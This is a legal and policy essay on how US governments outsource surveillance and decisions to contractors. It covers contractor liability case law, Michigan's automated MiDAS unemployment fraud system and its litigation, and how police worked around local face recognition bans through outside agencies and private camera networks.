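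Data that only governments can buy is hardly publicly available in the ordinary sense, so an agency would need another of the order's grounds for collecting it. But that would not make the broker's own collection a forbidden activity. Section 2.12 therefore works fairly well against hiring someone to break the rules but poorly against buying what someone has already gathered. The order also gives nobody a right to sue, so courts have had little occasion to distinguish the two.

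### Work that only officials may do

Another kind of restriction limits which work an agency may hand over. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. The definition includes binding the government to a course of action and significantly affecting the life, liberty or property of private persons. But it normally excludes gathering information for officials and advising them, which is most of what a surveillance vendor does.

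The 1998 statute uses the definition to make agencies list the jobs that contractors could do. The general ban on contracting out the other jobs comes mostly from executive rules. A 2011 policy letter from OMB's Office of Federal Procurement Policy set out two tests. The first covers functions that are governmental by nature because they exercise sovereign power, such as arresting someone. The second covers functions that become governmental because of the discretion involved. A contractor may make choices within limits officials have set and under their oversight, but may not decide the overall course of action.

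The letter also covered contractors that only advise. Under it, an agency should not let a contractor become so involved, or its draft so close to the final product, that officials no longer make a real choice. By this test, an agency that acts on every name a vendor supplies, without the staff or knowledge to question any of them, has a problem even if an official signs each decision.

The federal acquisition rules listed examples of work that agencies may not contract out, including the "direct conduct of criminal investigations" and the direction and control of intelligence operations. Because the first example covered only "direct" conduct, contractors could still do much of an investigation's research. In April 2025 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the rules to keep only what statutes require or is otherwise essential to sound procurement. Agencies began to apply the rewritten text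 that year, before formal rulemaking. A rewrite can change the examples and procedures used to apply the statutory definition, but not the definition itself.

The ban rarely stops a contract. The agency that wants to outsource the work also decides whether the work is inherently governmental, and the 2011 letter says that it creates no rights enforceable in court. Losing bidders sometimes challenge contracts, but they usually want the work themselves and have little reason to argue that no company should have it. When an agency does find a problem, it can often add more supervision and keep the contractor.

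### The constitutional limit on private power

The Constitution's private nondelegation doctrine bars the government from giving a private party unsupervised governmental authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026). In the leading case, *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let some coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the whole industry. The Court objected especially that the producers' interests often conflicted with those of the businesses they would regulate.

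Congress tried again with a statute that let boards of coal companies propose prices, which an agency could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld it in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the agency's authority.

Litigation over Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, later addressed whether it counts as private. A 2008 statute had Amtrak and a federal agency jointly write performance standards that affected the freight railroads whose tracks Amtrak uses. The appeals court in Washington held in 2013 that this was an unlawful delegation to a private company. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2015, treating Amtrak as governmental because the government owned most of its stock, appointed most of its board and closely supervised it. The appeals court then struck down the arrangement again, this time because a company with a commercial stake should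 not regulate its rivals. In 2018 it let the standards go ahead after removing a provision that could have allowed an arbitrator to impose them without the agency's agreement.

The current rule comes from the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes phone and internet carriers pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural and poor customers. A private nonprofit, owned by an association of carriers, estimates the fund's costs and the carriers' revenues, and the FCC uses these estimates to set what each carrier owes. The challengers said the FCC rubber-stamped the nonprofit's figures.

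Justice Kagan, writing for six justices, answered that the agency's approval was enough, "regardless of how freely given", because the private recommendations could not take effect without it. She added that the two bodies might show no open disagreement because they settle their differences informally or because the nonprofit's task leaves little to dispute. That reasoning is fair for a body that mostly adds up figures under detailed rules, but it is less reassuring when the private party's judgment is hard to check and the official approving it has no independent information.

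The constitutional test is therefore less demanding than the 2011 policy letter, because it requires only that officials have the power to make a real choice, not that they still make one. According to a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, also titled *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), Justice Jackson agreed with the result but questioned whether the private doctrine is viable at all.

Lower courts still disagree about how much supervision is enough. A 2020 statute let a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules for horse racing. Congress later gave the Federal Trade Commission more power over the rules. On December 17, 2025 (State Bar of Michigan, *e-Journal Summary*, 2026), the Sixth Circuit upheld the amended statute in *State of Oklahoma v. United States*, relying on *Consumers' Research*.

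The Fifth Circuit (2026) held in June that *Consumers' Research* did not change its analysis, and it again found a constitutional violation. It objected mainly to enforcement, because the corporation can investigate, fine and sue people, while the commission can correct it only afterwards. Oklahoma has asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's decision, and the federal government filed its response in August (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026, *Brief for the Federal Respondents*).

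These cases concerned the role of a company or nonprofit in regulating other businesses or calculating what they had to pay. None of them cancelled an ordinary government purchase. A broker that sells location data exercises no governmental power, and a vendor that sends an agency a list of suspects has only given advice.

A contractor could still be doing work that may not be handed over if its output took effect by itself. Suppose a company's system stops someone's benefit payments as soon as it flags them for fraud, and an official reviews the case only if the person complains. That resembles the enforcement scheme the Fifth Circuit rejected. The agency would answer that it had made the decision in advance, by ordering payments to stop whenever the system raised a flag. That answer is stronger if the agency, rather than the company, wrote the criteria for a flag.

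## Who can be held liable after outsourcing

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud using a computer system that private companies had designed and built. Usually no official looked at the case. State reviewers later withdrew most of the accusations. The lawsuits lasted almost nine years, and what each person recovered depended heavily on whom they sued and when the state had first taken their money.

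When a contractor harms someone, a court can make the company, the agency or the agency's officials pay damages, order the practice to stop, or exclude the resulting evidence from a criminal trial. The rules differ for federal and state contractors, and people harmed by a state's contractor generally have stronger constitutional claims.

### Suing a federal contractor

Section 1983 covers people who act under state law, and Congress has never passed an equivalent for people who act under federal law. The Supreme Court partly filled the gap in *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), when it let a man sue federal narcotics agents for damages directly under the Fourth Amendment. In two later cases about privately run facilities for federal prisoners, the Court ruled out almost all such suits against contractors.

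In *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that a prisoner could not sue a company for violating the Constitution while running a halfway house for the federal Bureau of Prisons. John Malesko, who had a heart condition and lived on the fifth floor, alleged that an employee had refused to let him use the elevator, and that he had a heart attack on the stairs and fell. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that such suits, known as *Bivens* suits, exist to deter individual officers, and that a prisoner in a government-run facility could not have sued the Bureau either.

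That left the company's employees as possible defendants. Richard Pollard, who had injured his elbows at a privately run federal prison in California, alleged that guards made him wear painful restraints and that staff ignored a doctor's instructions. In *Minneci v. Pollard* (2012), the Court held, eight to one, that he could not sue the employees under the Eighth Amendment because state tort law, the ordinary law of injuries, already gave him a remedy. Prisoners can generally bring state tort claims against private guards, although federal law bars such claims against federal guards. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that the state remedy need not match the constitutional one exactly.

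Tort law handles an untreated injury much better than it handles surveillance. If a federal contractor wrongly tracked someone, that person could sue for intrusion upon seclusion, which in most states requires an intentional intrusion that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. But a contractor that only analysed data someone else had collected would deny intruding on anything. If the contractor put someone on a list because of their politics, and the entry was accurate, no traditional tort clearly applies.

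*Minneci* covers only the kinds of conduct that tort law usually addresses, so a plaintiff with a different injury could argue that they could still bring a constitutional claim. That argument now has little chance of succeeding. The Supreme Court's decision in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) "all but eliminated" damages claims based directly on the federal Constitution, according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022).

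### Private guards and a hired lawyer

A plaintiff who shows that a state's contractor acted under color of state law can sue under Section 1983. The defendant may then claim qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a right so clearly established that any reasonable official would have known of it. The Supreme Court has granted this protection to some private individuals and refused it to others.

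In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), a Tennessee prisoner alleged that two guards at a privately run prison had fastened his restraints too tightly. The Court held, five to four, that the guards could not claim qualified immunity. Breyer, writing for the majority, found no firm tradition of immunity for private jailers. He also thought private guards needed immunity less than public ones, because a company whose guards are too timid or too aggressive can lose its contract to a competitor, and the company can buy insurance and reward good work. Scalia answered in dissent that there is no real market when public officials are the only buyers and spend other people's money. His point applies equally to companies that sell surveillance tools only to governments.

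In *Filarsky v. Delia* (2012), the city of Rialto, California, suspected a firefighter of working on his house while on sick leave and hired Steve Filarsky, a private employment lawyer, to question him. On Filarsky's advice, the fire chief ordered the man to bring building insulation out of his house to show that he had not installed it. The firefighter sued everyone involved. A lower court gave the city's officials immunity but not Filarsky, and the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision against Filarsky. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that governments have long relied on part-time and temporary help, and that a lawyer working beside immune officials would otherwise face liability alone.

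This result is consistent with *Richardson*, because Breyer limited that decision to a company that takes on a large, lengthy job for profit, with little direct supervision. A vendor that runs a state's fraud detection for years resembles the prison company, while a data analyst whom a police department hires for a month to work beside its detectives resembles Filarsky. Many arrangements fall between these two, and close supervision strengthens the contractor's claim to immunity.

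Most federal appeals courts do not hold a company liable under Section 1983 merely because an employee broke the law. The plaintiff must trace the harm to the company's own policy or custom. This rule protects a prison company with one violent guard more than it protects a software vendor, whose design choices affect everyone the system processes.

### Doing as the government told them

Federal contractors can also defend themselves by showing that the government ordered what they did. The defence comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), in which a company built dikes in the Missouri River under a federal contract. As expected, the work washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The Court held that the company was not liable because the government had validly authorized the work and the company had stayed within the government's instructions. The family could still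 seek compensation from the government for taking their land.

The advertising agency Campbell-Ewald tried to use the defence after running a recruiting campaign for the Navy. The Navy had approved text messages only to people who had agreed to receive them, but a subcontractor sent them to others, including Jose Gomez, who said he had never agreed. He sued under a federal law against unwanted calls and messages. In *Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez* (2016), the Court let his case go ahead by six votes to three, though the dissent concerned a settlement offer, not contractors. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that contractors do not share the government's full immunity, and that a company that breaks both the law and its instructions has no protection. The agency could be liable even though another company had sent the messages, which matters for any supply chain with several companies.

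In February 2026, the Supreme Court decided what kind of protection *Yearsley* gives. The case concerned an immigration detention center in Aurora, Colorado, that GEO Group runs for ICE. Alejandro Menocal, a former detainee, sued on behalf of people held there. He alleged that GEO forced them to clean common areas without pay, under threat of up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, and paid them a dollar a day for other work. GEO argued that ICE had authorized these policies. The trial judge found that the contract did not require GEO to adopt them, and GEO tried to appeal before trial.

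All nine justices ruled against GEO in *GEO Group v. Menocal*, and six of them joined Justice Kagan's opinion in full. Kagan wrote that *Yearsley* is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued, because it protects only contractors that acted lawfully. A contractor that loses a *Yearsley* argument before trial must therefore wait until the end of the case to appeal. Plaintiffs can keep the case moving toward trial in the meantime, and a company that expects years of litigation has more reason to settle.

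Two months later, the Court dealt with a case about a military contractor in a war zone. In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, an Afghan employee of the contractor Fluor, detonated a suicide vest at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. Winston Hencely, an Army specialist who had confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. An Army investigation blamed Fluor for failing to supervise Nayeb, and Hencely sued the company under South Carolina law.

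The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) describes the question in *Hencely v. Fluor* as whether to extend *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). *Boyle* protects a manufacturer from state-law claims over the design of military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers that only the manufacturer knew about. On April 22, 2026, the Supreme Court refused, six to three, to extend that protection to Fluor. According to the law firm Bracewell (2026), Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that state law does not conflict with federal law when the government neither required nor authorized the conduct at issue. Hencely must still prove his case, which the Court sent back to the Fourth Circuit.

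A federal contractor is therefore safest when it has a specific, lawful instruction and follows it closely. A vendor has much less protection when the agency orders a result and leaves the method to the vendor, so vendors have reason to ask for detailed written orders. Those orders can also help an injured person, because they are good evidence that the government directed the conduct. Vendors can also charge more. After *Hencely*, Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defense contractors were likely to reconsider their pricing.

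The drawback of protecting contractors who follow lawful instructions is that anyone harmed has to seek payment from the government, which may be immune. The family in *Yearsley* at least had a claim for their land, but someone who loses a job because a contractor carefully followed a lawful but badly designed procedure may have no claim against anyone. *Yearsley* also gives contractors little reason to object to lawful but unwise instructions, whereas *Boyle* rewards manufacturers for disclosing the dangers they know about.

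### Claims against the agency

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for wrongs committed by its employees, but its definition of an employee excludes contractors. It also bars claims about discretionary policy choices, which may include hiring a particular company. At the state level, plaintiffs cannot use Section 1983 to get damages from a state or its agencies. They can sue officials personally, subject to qualified immunity, or a city over its own policies.

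Courts can order an agency to stop more easily than they can make it pay damages. Federal law lets people seek such orders against federal agencies, and a long-standing doctrine allows them against state officials who are violating the federal Constitution. A federal court's order also binds companies that knowingly act together with the agency, so the agency cannot avoid the order by having a contractor continue the prohibited conduct.

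Standing to sue is difficult to prove. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed, five to four, a challenge to surveillance under Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not show that the government was about to collect their own communications. The Baltimore activists could show that planes had photographed almost the whole city. Someone who only suspects that an agency has bought their location history is in a much weaker position.

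Excluding evidence helps only criminal defendants, and it does not compensate them. In *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that the exclusionary rule generally does not apply in deportation hearings. An immigrant whom ICE finds through a contractor's unlawful search may therefore be unable to keep the results out of the deportation hearing.

### How Michigan's system found fraud

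The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared unemployment claims with records from employers and government agencies. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account that former claimants might no longer check. Failing to reply or choosing certain answers led to a finding of fraud. The state then demanded repayment with penalties, and could garnish wages and seize tax refunds. Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) summarises the case's central allegation that no human took part in the fraud decision.

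One source of error was income spreading. When an employer reported only a person's total pay for a quarter, MiDAS could divide that sum evenly across the weeks. Someone who had worked in January and claimed benefits in March then appeared to have been working in March and hiding it.

The state turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases, and that a first review of some of them had found it wrong 93 percent of the time. Articles about MiDAS often repeat that figure, but the state's final percentage was lower. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reported that the fraud allegations from those two years involved 49,910 people. Reviewers reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had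 made alone, and 44 percent of another 22,589 that staff had worked on after the computer flagged them. In total, they reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70 percent of those reviewed.

The agency wrote that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The distinction mattered a great deal to them because the penalties depended on intent.

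The 44 percent rate is a poor result for human review. Staff may have received different kinds of cases, so the two rates do not measure exactly how much people improved the system. But many of the staff's mistakes had the same source as the computer's. About halfway through the review of staff-assisted cases, 72 percent of the reversals were due to averaged quarterly wages, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

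### The case against the vendors

In 2017 several of the accused filed a federal suit, *Cahoo*, against three contractors and nineteen agency employees. Two of the contractors, CSG Government Solutions and FAST Enterprises, were still defendants in 2021. CSG had advised the state and managed the project, and FAST had built MiDAS from its commercial tax software. Both argued that the agency, not they, had caused the harm.

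The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* declined to end the case before trial on the basis of that argument. CSG had helped draft a tender requiring software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". It had also recommended prorating earnings when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied better information. The agency adopted that advice but ignored CSG's suggestion to make the questionnaires clearer. Judge David Lawson thought a jury could find that the agency's faulty decisions were a foreseeable result of CSG's recommendations.

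FAST had a better argument, because it may have had little control over the policies it programmed. But it had contracted to design a system that complied with state and federal law, and the evidence conflicted on whether its staff had helped write the defective forms. FAST also said that it had followed the state's directions in good faith. Lawson held that private companies cannot claim qualified immunity but can raise a good-faith defence, which protects those who relied on the law as it then stood. Michigan law already required the agency to designate representatives to examine claims, and a computer did not qualify as a representative. "Just following orders" was no defence when the company had reason to question the order. *Yearsley* similarly does not protect a contractor whose instructions were unlawful.

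Lawson's decision allowed the claims to go to trial but did not find the vendors liable. He had already refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone MiDAS had accused, and only four plaintiffs remained. Three had gone bankrupt without listing their legal claims as assets, and the vendors argued that those claims therefore belonged to the bankruptcy trustees.

The officials eventually escaped liability. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit denied them qualified immunity at an early stage because the plaintiffs alleged that the state had cut off benefits without proper notice or a hearing, which earlier cases clearly forbade. The evidence later showed that the four plaintiffs had already stopped receiving benefits when the system accused them, and that the state took their money months or years later, after sending notices that explained how to appeal. In *Cahoo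 v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the court gave the last two supervisors immunity because no earlier decision had clearly made that procedure unconstitutional. It did not decide whether the procedure was constitutional.

This left only the companies, which had no such immunity. InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K* reported that they settled with the four plaintiffs for $180,000 in January 2024. Both companies maintained that they would have won at trial. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether a vendor is liable for building an unconstitutional decision process at a state's request, so the 2021 opinion is useful to future plaintiffs but binds no other court.

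### What the state paid

A separate federal suit sought changes to the system. In a 2017 settlement, the agency agreed to have trained staff decide fraud cases, send notices by mail as well as email, and delay collection during appeals. It also had to review each computer-generated case and stop income spreading, according to Bridge Michigan. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stressed that many of these reforms were already in place. Federal regulators and a member of Congress had also pressed the agency, so the reforms were not due to the suit alone. But the settlement made the changes binding, and it helped people who had never hired a lawyer. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

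The plaintiffs in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* sought damages from the state under Michigan's constitution. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court let the case continue, but only for people from whom the state had first collected money on or after March 9, 2015. In July 2022 the same court held, four to three, that the plaintiffs could seek damages. Governmental immunity is not a defence to such claims. The Institute for Justice's *Michigan* explains that damages are available unless the constitution gives another branch the job of enforcing the right or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy.

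Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge approved the settlement in January 2024. About 3,200 people shared it, or roughly $6,250 each before legal fees. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, writes that they would recover more than the agency had wrongly taken. But only about 6 percent of the people in the final review qualified, largely because of the 2019 cut-off date.

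The vendors paid $180,000, less than half of one percent of what the state paid in refunds and damages, although they also had to pay for seven years of litigation. The state was the better source of compensation because it had collected the money and Michigan's highest court allowed the claim. If a federal agency had run the same system, *Egbert* would probably have blocked a similar constitutional claim for damages, and *Malesko* would have blocked one against the companies.

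## Bans on a tool, and what police and agencies obtained from others

Michigan's refunds and settlements came after the harm, but some city councils have tried to act earlier by banning a tool outright. The tool is most often face recognition software, which compares a face in a photograph or video with a database of known faces. By May 2024, according to MacMillan (2024) in the Washington Post, 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted to stop their police from using it, largely because of concerns about errors and racial bias. Whether police in those places were still allowed to ask another department, a state office or a company to run a search depended on a few words in each ordinance.

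### How the ordinances differ

San Francisco's 2019 ban, the first by any city, covers face recognition and "any information obtained from" it. But the words "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device" come after both, so a police lawyer could argue that the ban doesn't cover a match from another town's computer.

Two other clauses suggest that the ban covers more than the city's own devices, since neither would make much sense otherwise. One excuses a department that receives face recognition information by accident, as long as it did not "request or solicit" the information and logs it in its annual surveillance report. The other generally lets departments use what outsiders gather with surveillance technology, except for anything the face recognition ban restricts. In March 2024, voters loosened the approval rules for new police technology but left this ban in place.

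The simpler ordinance of the City of Somerville (2019), in Massachusetts, covers "any information obtained from a face surveillance system" without specifying whose system, and it binds the city's contractors and vendors. It also bars the resulting evidence from trials, although a city probably cannot tell a state court what to admit.

The version of Boston City Council's *Ordinance Banning Facial Recognition Technology in Boston* (2020) that two councilors filed in May also applied to contractors and vendors, and it covered information derived from face surveillance. But it let officials use evidence about a specific crime that "may have been generated from a face surveillance system". The Dorchester Reporter (2020) wrote that the version the council passed allowed this only if the data did not come from city-owned cameras. Boston's police therefore cannot hire a company to run searches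 for them, but within that limit they can act on a match that another agency sends.

Pittsburgh's ban is much narrower. It does not affect databases and technology that "another government entity" operates. Ricky Burgess, a council member who voted for it under protest, told colleagues that it "does not stop facial recognition". The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) examined 17 bans and found six cities where officials had said that police could still get results from others. Police in Madison, Wisconsin, could use face recognition that businesses provided, while police in Easthampton, Massachusetts, could accept results from other law enforcement agencies but not from businesses.

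In Northampton, Massachusetts, the police chief thought her officers could use both. Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the ACLU, replied that the city's ban forbids spending any resources on face recognition, including staff time, and has "no carve-outs". An officer who reads a match and follows it up is spending time on it. But nobody seems to have tested this in court, so in practice her officers followed the chief's reading.

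Portland, Oregon, closed most of these gaps in 2020. The city's ordinance, *Prohibit the acquisition and use of Face Recognition Technologies by City bureaus*, forbids bureaus to "knowingly acquire, request, use, access or retain" information derived from face recognition. Bureaus also may not direct an outsider to use the technology on the city's behalf or knowingly let one use it on city property. A bureau that receives a match by accident must stop using it as soon as it learns the match's source, and must report that source to the council at a public hearing within 60 days.

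A second Portland law, *Chapter 34.10 Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities*, applies to private businesses in places open to the public, such as shops and restaurants. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that people can sue violators for up to $1,000 per day. The law limits the supply of matches as well as the demand for them. But it covers only Portland and does not apply to government agencies, so a sheriff in the next county can still run a search.

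Enforcement against the cities is weak. Both Portland and San Francisco let people sue for a court order, but only after giving the city 30 days to correct the violation. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors amended the *Administrative Code* in 2019 partly to rule out lawsuits over violations that the city had corrected in time. A department probably could not correct a search that had already led officers to a suspect, but it could promise not to do it again and post a notice on its website, and that might be enough to prevent a lawsuit.

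### San Francisco and Austin

A case in 2020 tested the wording of San Francisco's ban. The city's police circulated a photograph of a man suspected of illegally firing a gun, and a regional intelligence center, which the ban did not bind, replied with a name from a face recognition search. The police said they had not asked for the search and officers had already recognised the man. Mike Sena, the center's director, said "we are not going to just sit on it" if his analysts identified a possible murder suspect.

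Officers sought other searches deliberately. MacMillan found that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies for at least five face searches since the ban took effect. Two officers asked a state and local intelligence center to identify suspects in a robbery, an aggravated assault and stabbings in 2020 and 2021, and one of them also asked the police in neighboring Daly City. None of the searches produced a match. A police spokesman said that the requests violated the ordinance and that the department had not authorized them. Internal investigators examined all five, but the department would not say whether it had disciplined anyone. The city imposed no consequences.

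Police in Austin, Texas, received the results of at least 13 searches from the police in Leander, a suburb with a subscription to Clearview AI. Emails from May 2022 to January 2024 show that Austin officers explicitly asked for searches at least six times. In at least seven other cases, Leander sent results without a clear request. Some of the searches appear to have produced matches. "That's him! Thank you very much," one Austin officer wrote about a man whom prosecutors later charged with aggravated assault. The Austin department said that neither it nor the city had authorized this, and that it would review the cases.

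Austin's council had foreseen the problem. Its resolution also covers "information obtained" from face recognition, with an exception, subject to the city manager's approval, for imminent danger. The wording did not prevent the searches in either city, but it affected how police could defend them afterwards. San Francisco's police had to concede a violation, whereas Pittsburgh's police could have pointed to an exemption.

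San Francisco's five requests are known because the ordinance requires an annual report on surveillance technology. Austin's became public through records requests and confidential sources. One Leander officer had run most of the searches. These counts are therefore minimums and do not measure how common the practice is. MacMillan notes that police rarely mention face recognition in their reports, even where it is legal. Prosecutors in most places do not have to tell defendants about it, because officials treat a match as a lead rather than as evidence. If a city has no reported requests, its officers may have followed the ban, or its records may be poor.

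### The private cameras of New Orleans

New Orleans banned face recognition in December 2020, a month after The Lens revealed that the police had been using it despite years of denials, according to the news site's *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing and other surveillance* (2020). In July 2022, at the mayor's urging, the city council voted 4 to 2 to allow it again for 39 violent crimes, according to Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops* (2022).

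The 2022 ordinance set up a slow procedure for face recognition searches. An officer had to send a still image to a state center in Baton Rouge, where at least two trained examiners had to agree on a match. The department had to report its searches to the council and could not use face recognition as a "surveillance tool" to track people in public. But The Marshall Project (2025) pointed out that the rules were written on the assumption that the police would do the searching.

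By early 2023, a nonprofit called Project NOLA was running face recognition on cameras in New Orleans. Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer, runs the group, which has access to about 5,000 cameras, mostly on homes and businesses. He used an $87,000 bequest to buy cameras with face recognition, and eventually had more than 200 of them. They compared everyone who walked past with a watch list that Lagarde had compiled, partly from police mug shots. Project NOLA wrote in 2023 that its database held more than 30,000 "local suspected and known criminals". When the software found a match, it sent the person's name and location to an app on officers' phones.

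The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed the arrangement that May. The cameras had played a role in at least 34 arrests, according to Project NOLA's Facebook posts. The newspaper found at least four people whom prosecutors had charged only with nonviolent crimes, which the ordinance did not allow the police to investigate with face recognition. The department included none of the cases in its reports to the council. In most of the arrests for which the newspaper got detailed records, officers had not mentioned face recognition in their reports either.

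The city did not pay Project NOLA or have a contract with it, so some officials argued that the ordinance did not cover its alerts. Jason Williams, the district attorney, compared Lagarde to a neighbor who sees a crime from her window and reports it. That comparison might fit an alert nobody had asked for, but it does not fit a 2024 case in which a detective looking for a phone thief sent Lagarde still images and asked for help. Lagarde identified a suspect, added his face to the watch list after the police got an arrest warrant, and alerted officers when a camera detected him in the French Quarter. Courts also give weight to whether an officer asked for a private search when they decide whether it counts as the government's.

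The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused the alerts in April 2025. A captain had raised concerns during an internal review, and the newspaper had been requesting records since February. Kirkpatrick told Lagarde to keep the alerts off until she was sure they met "all the requirements of the law and policies". While the app was paused, the cameras kept running and Project NOLA's staff still received the alerts. Lagarde said the staff passed on suspects' locations by phone, text and email.

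A police official then drafted an ordinance to legalize live face recognition, which would have made New Orleans the first American city to formally permit it. The council postponed a vote in the summer and again in September, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025), and never passed the ordinance.

In November 2025, seven months after the pause, officers were still sending Lagarde photographs of people they wanted to find, according to emails described in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026). Lagarde told one detective that he had "reactivated your account". Matthew Wollenweber, a local security researcher who had obtained the emails through records requests, filed a complaint against the officers. The department dismissed it, reasoning that sending the photographs was not a "use" of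 face recognition.

Stanley, who works for the ACLU, concludes that the searches probably continued into 2026 but acknowledges that he has no proof. Wollenweber had received no records from after November.

The department could not have made this argument under San Francisco's or Portland's wording, because both rules cover requests as well as use. Portland's rules would also have placed tighter limits on Project NOLA itself, which had police permission to put cameras on city property. The reporting duty in New Orleans failed for the same reason as the ban, since a department will not report something it does not regard as a use. An undated draft policy, the New Orleans Police Department's *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, would fix the reporting problem by making officers log every request, including those made through "any outside entity". But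 it would also let them use face recognition to locate people, which the council had refused to approve.

### The case for access

Supporters of live alerts in New Orleans can point to two emergencies in 2025, the New Year's Day attack that killed 14 people on Bourbon Street and the escape of ten men from the city jail in May. The Washington Post's *New Orleans pushes to legalize police use of ‘facial surveillance’* (2025) reported that cameras with face recognition had been useful in both. Oliver Thomas, a council member who sponsored the draft ordinance, called the technology a tool against "mass violence and mass murders and attacks".

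Investigators complained that the official procedure took too long, and between October 2022 and the spring of 2025 it helped in only one case that led to an arrest. The informal arrangement produced dozens of arrests, which gave officers a strong reason to prefer it.

How much the alerts improved public safety is less clear. The figure of 34 arrests comes from the organization that ran the cameras, and nobody has published how many alerts were wrong or how many of the suspects the police would have found anyway. Violent crime in New Orleans was already at a historic low. An outside review of the Bourbon Street attack recommended drones and other new tools but not face recognition. Kirkpatrick proposed a live system that would be barred from identifying people at protests and run by the city itself, which would at least put the watch list under public control.

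### License plates and federal searches

License plate cameras raise the same problem on a national scale. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, sells police departments cameras that record passing cars and store their plates in a searchable database. Departments can give one another access to their cameras, and many joined a network that let officers across the country search them. But California bars its police from sharing plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies, and Illinois forbids sharing it for investigations into abortion or immigration status.

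In May 2025, 404 Media reported that search records from the police in Danville, Illinois, showed more than 4,000 searches that local officers around the country had run for federal agencies or with an apparent immigration purpose. Flock's software asks for a reason for each search, and some officers had typed "immigration" or "ICE". ICE could benefit from the cameras without a contract with Flock, just as Austin's police could benefit from Clearview without one.

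That August, an audit by the Illinois secretary of state found that Flock had given Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data. The company said it had paused its pilot programs with federal agencies. In October, researchers at the University of Washington reported that at least eight police departments in their state had shared their cameras directly with the Border Patrol. The Border Patrol had also searched the cameras of at least ten others that had not explicitly agreed.

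Flock removed federal agencies from its statewide and national searches, so they would need permission from each department. In some states it also began to block searches whose stated reason mentioned immigration or abortion. The first change is more useful, because the filter works only if officers give their real reason. Officers who know about the filter may also give vaguer reasons, which would make the logs less informative to auditors.

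Courts have given little help so far. In January 2026, a federal judge in Virginia ruled that Norfolk's network of Flock cameras did not record enough of people's movements to violate the Fourth Amendment. Five months later, in *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court protected just two hours of location data. That ruling does not settle whether camera networks like Norfolk's violate the Fourth Amendment, because a phone's location every two minutes reveals more than a few sightings of a car.

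### The spyware order and the FBI's contractor

In March 2023, President Biden ordered agencies not to make operational use of commercial spyware (software that companies sell for secretly getting into phones and computers) if they determined that it posed significant security risks to the government or significant risks of misuse by foreign governments. The order also forbids an agency to request or directly enable a third party's use of such spyware, and it counts that indirect use as the agency's own. New Orleans lacked this kind of wording.

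Within a week, the New York Times reported that a government contractor had bought Landmark, a phone-locating tool made by the Israeli spyware company NSO Group. The contractor had signed the deal in November 2021, days after the Commerce Department put NSO on a trade blacklist. The White House said it had not known about the contract, and the FBI began investigating which agency was responsible.

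The agency turned out to be the FBI, which had hired the contractor, Riva Networks, to help find fugitives in Mexico and had given it phone numbers to locate. According to the bureau, Riva used Landmark without telling it, and the FBI ended the contract after finding out.

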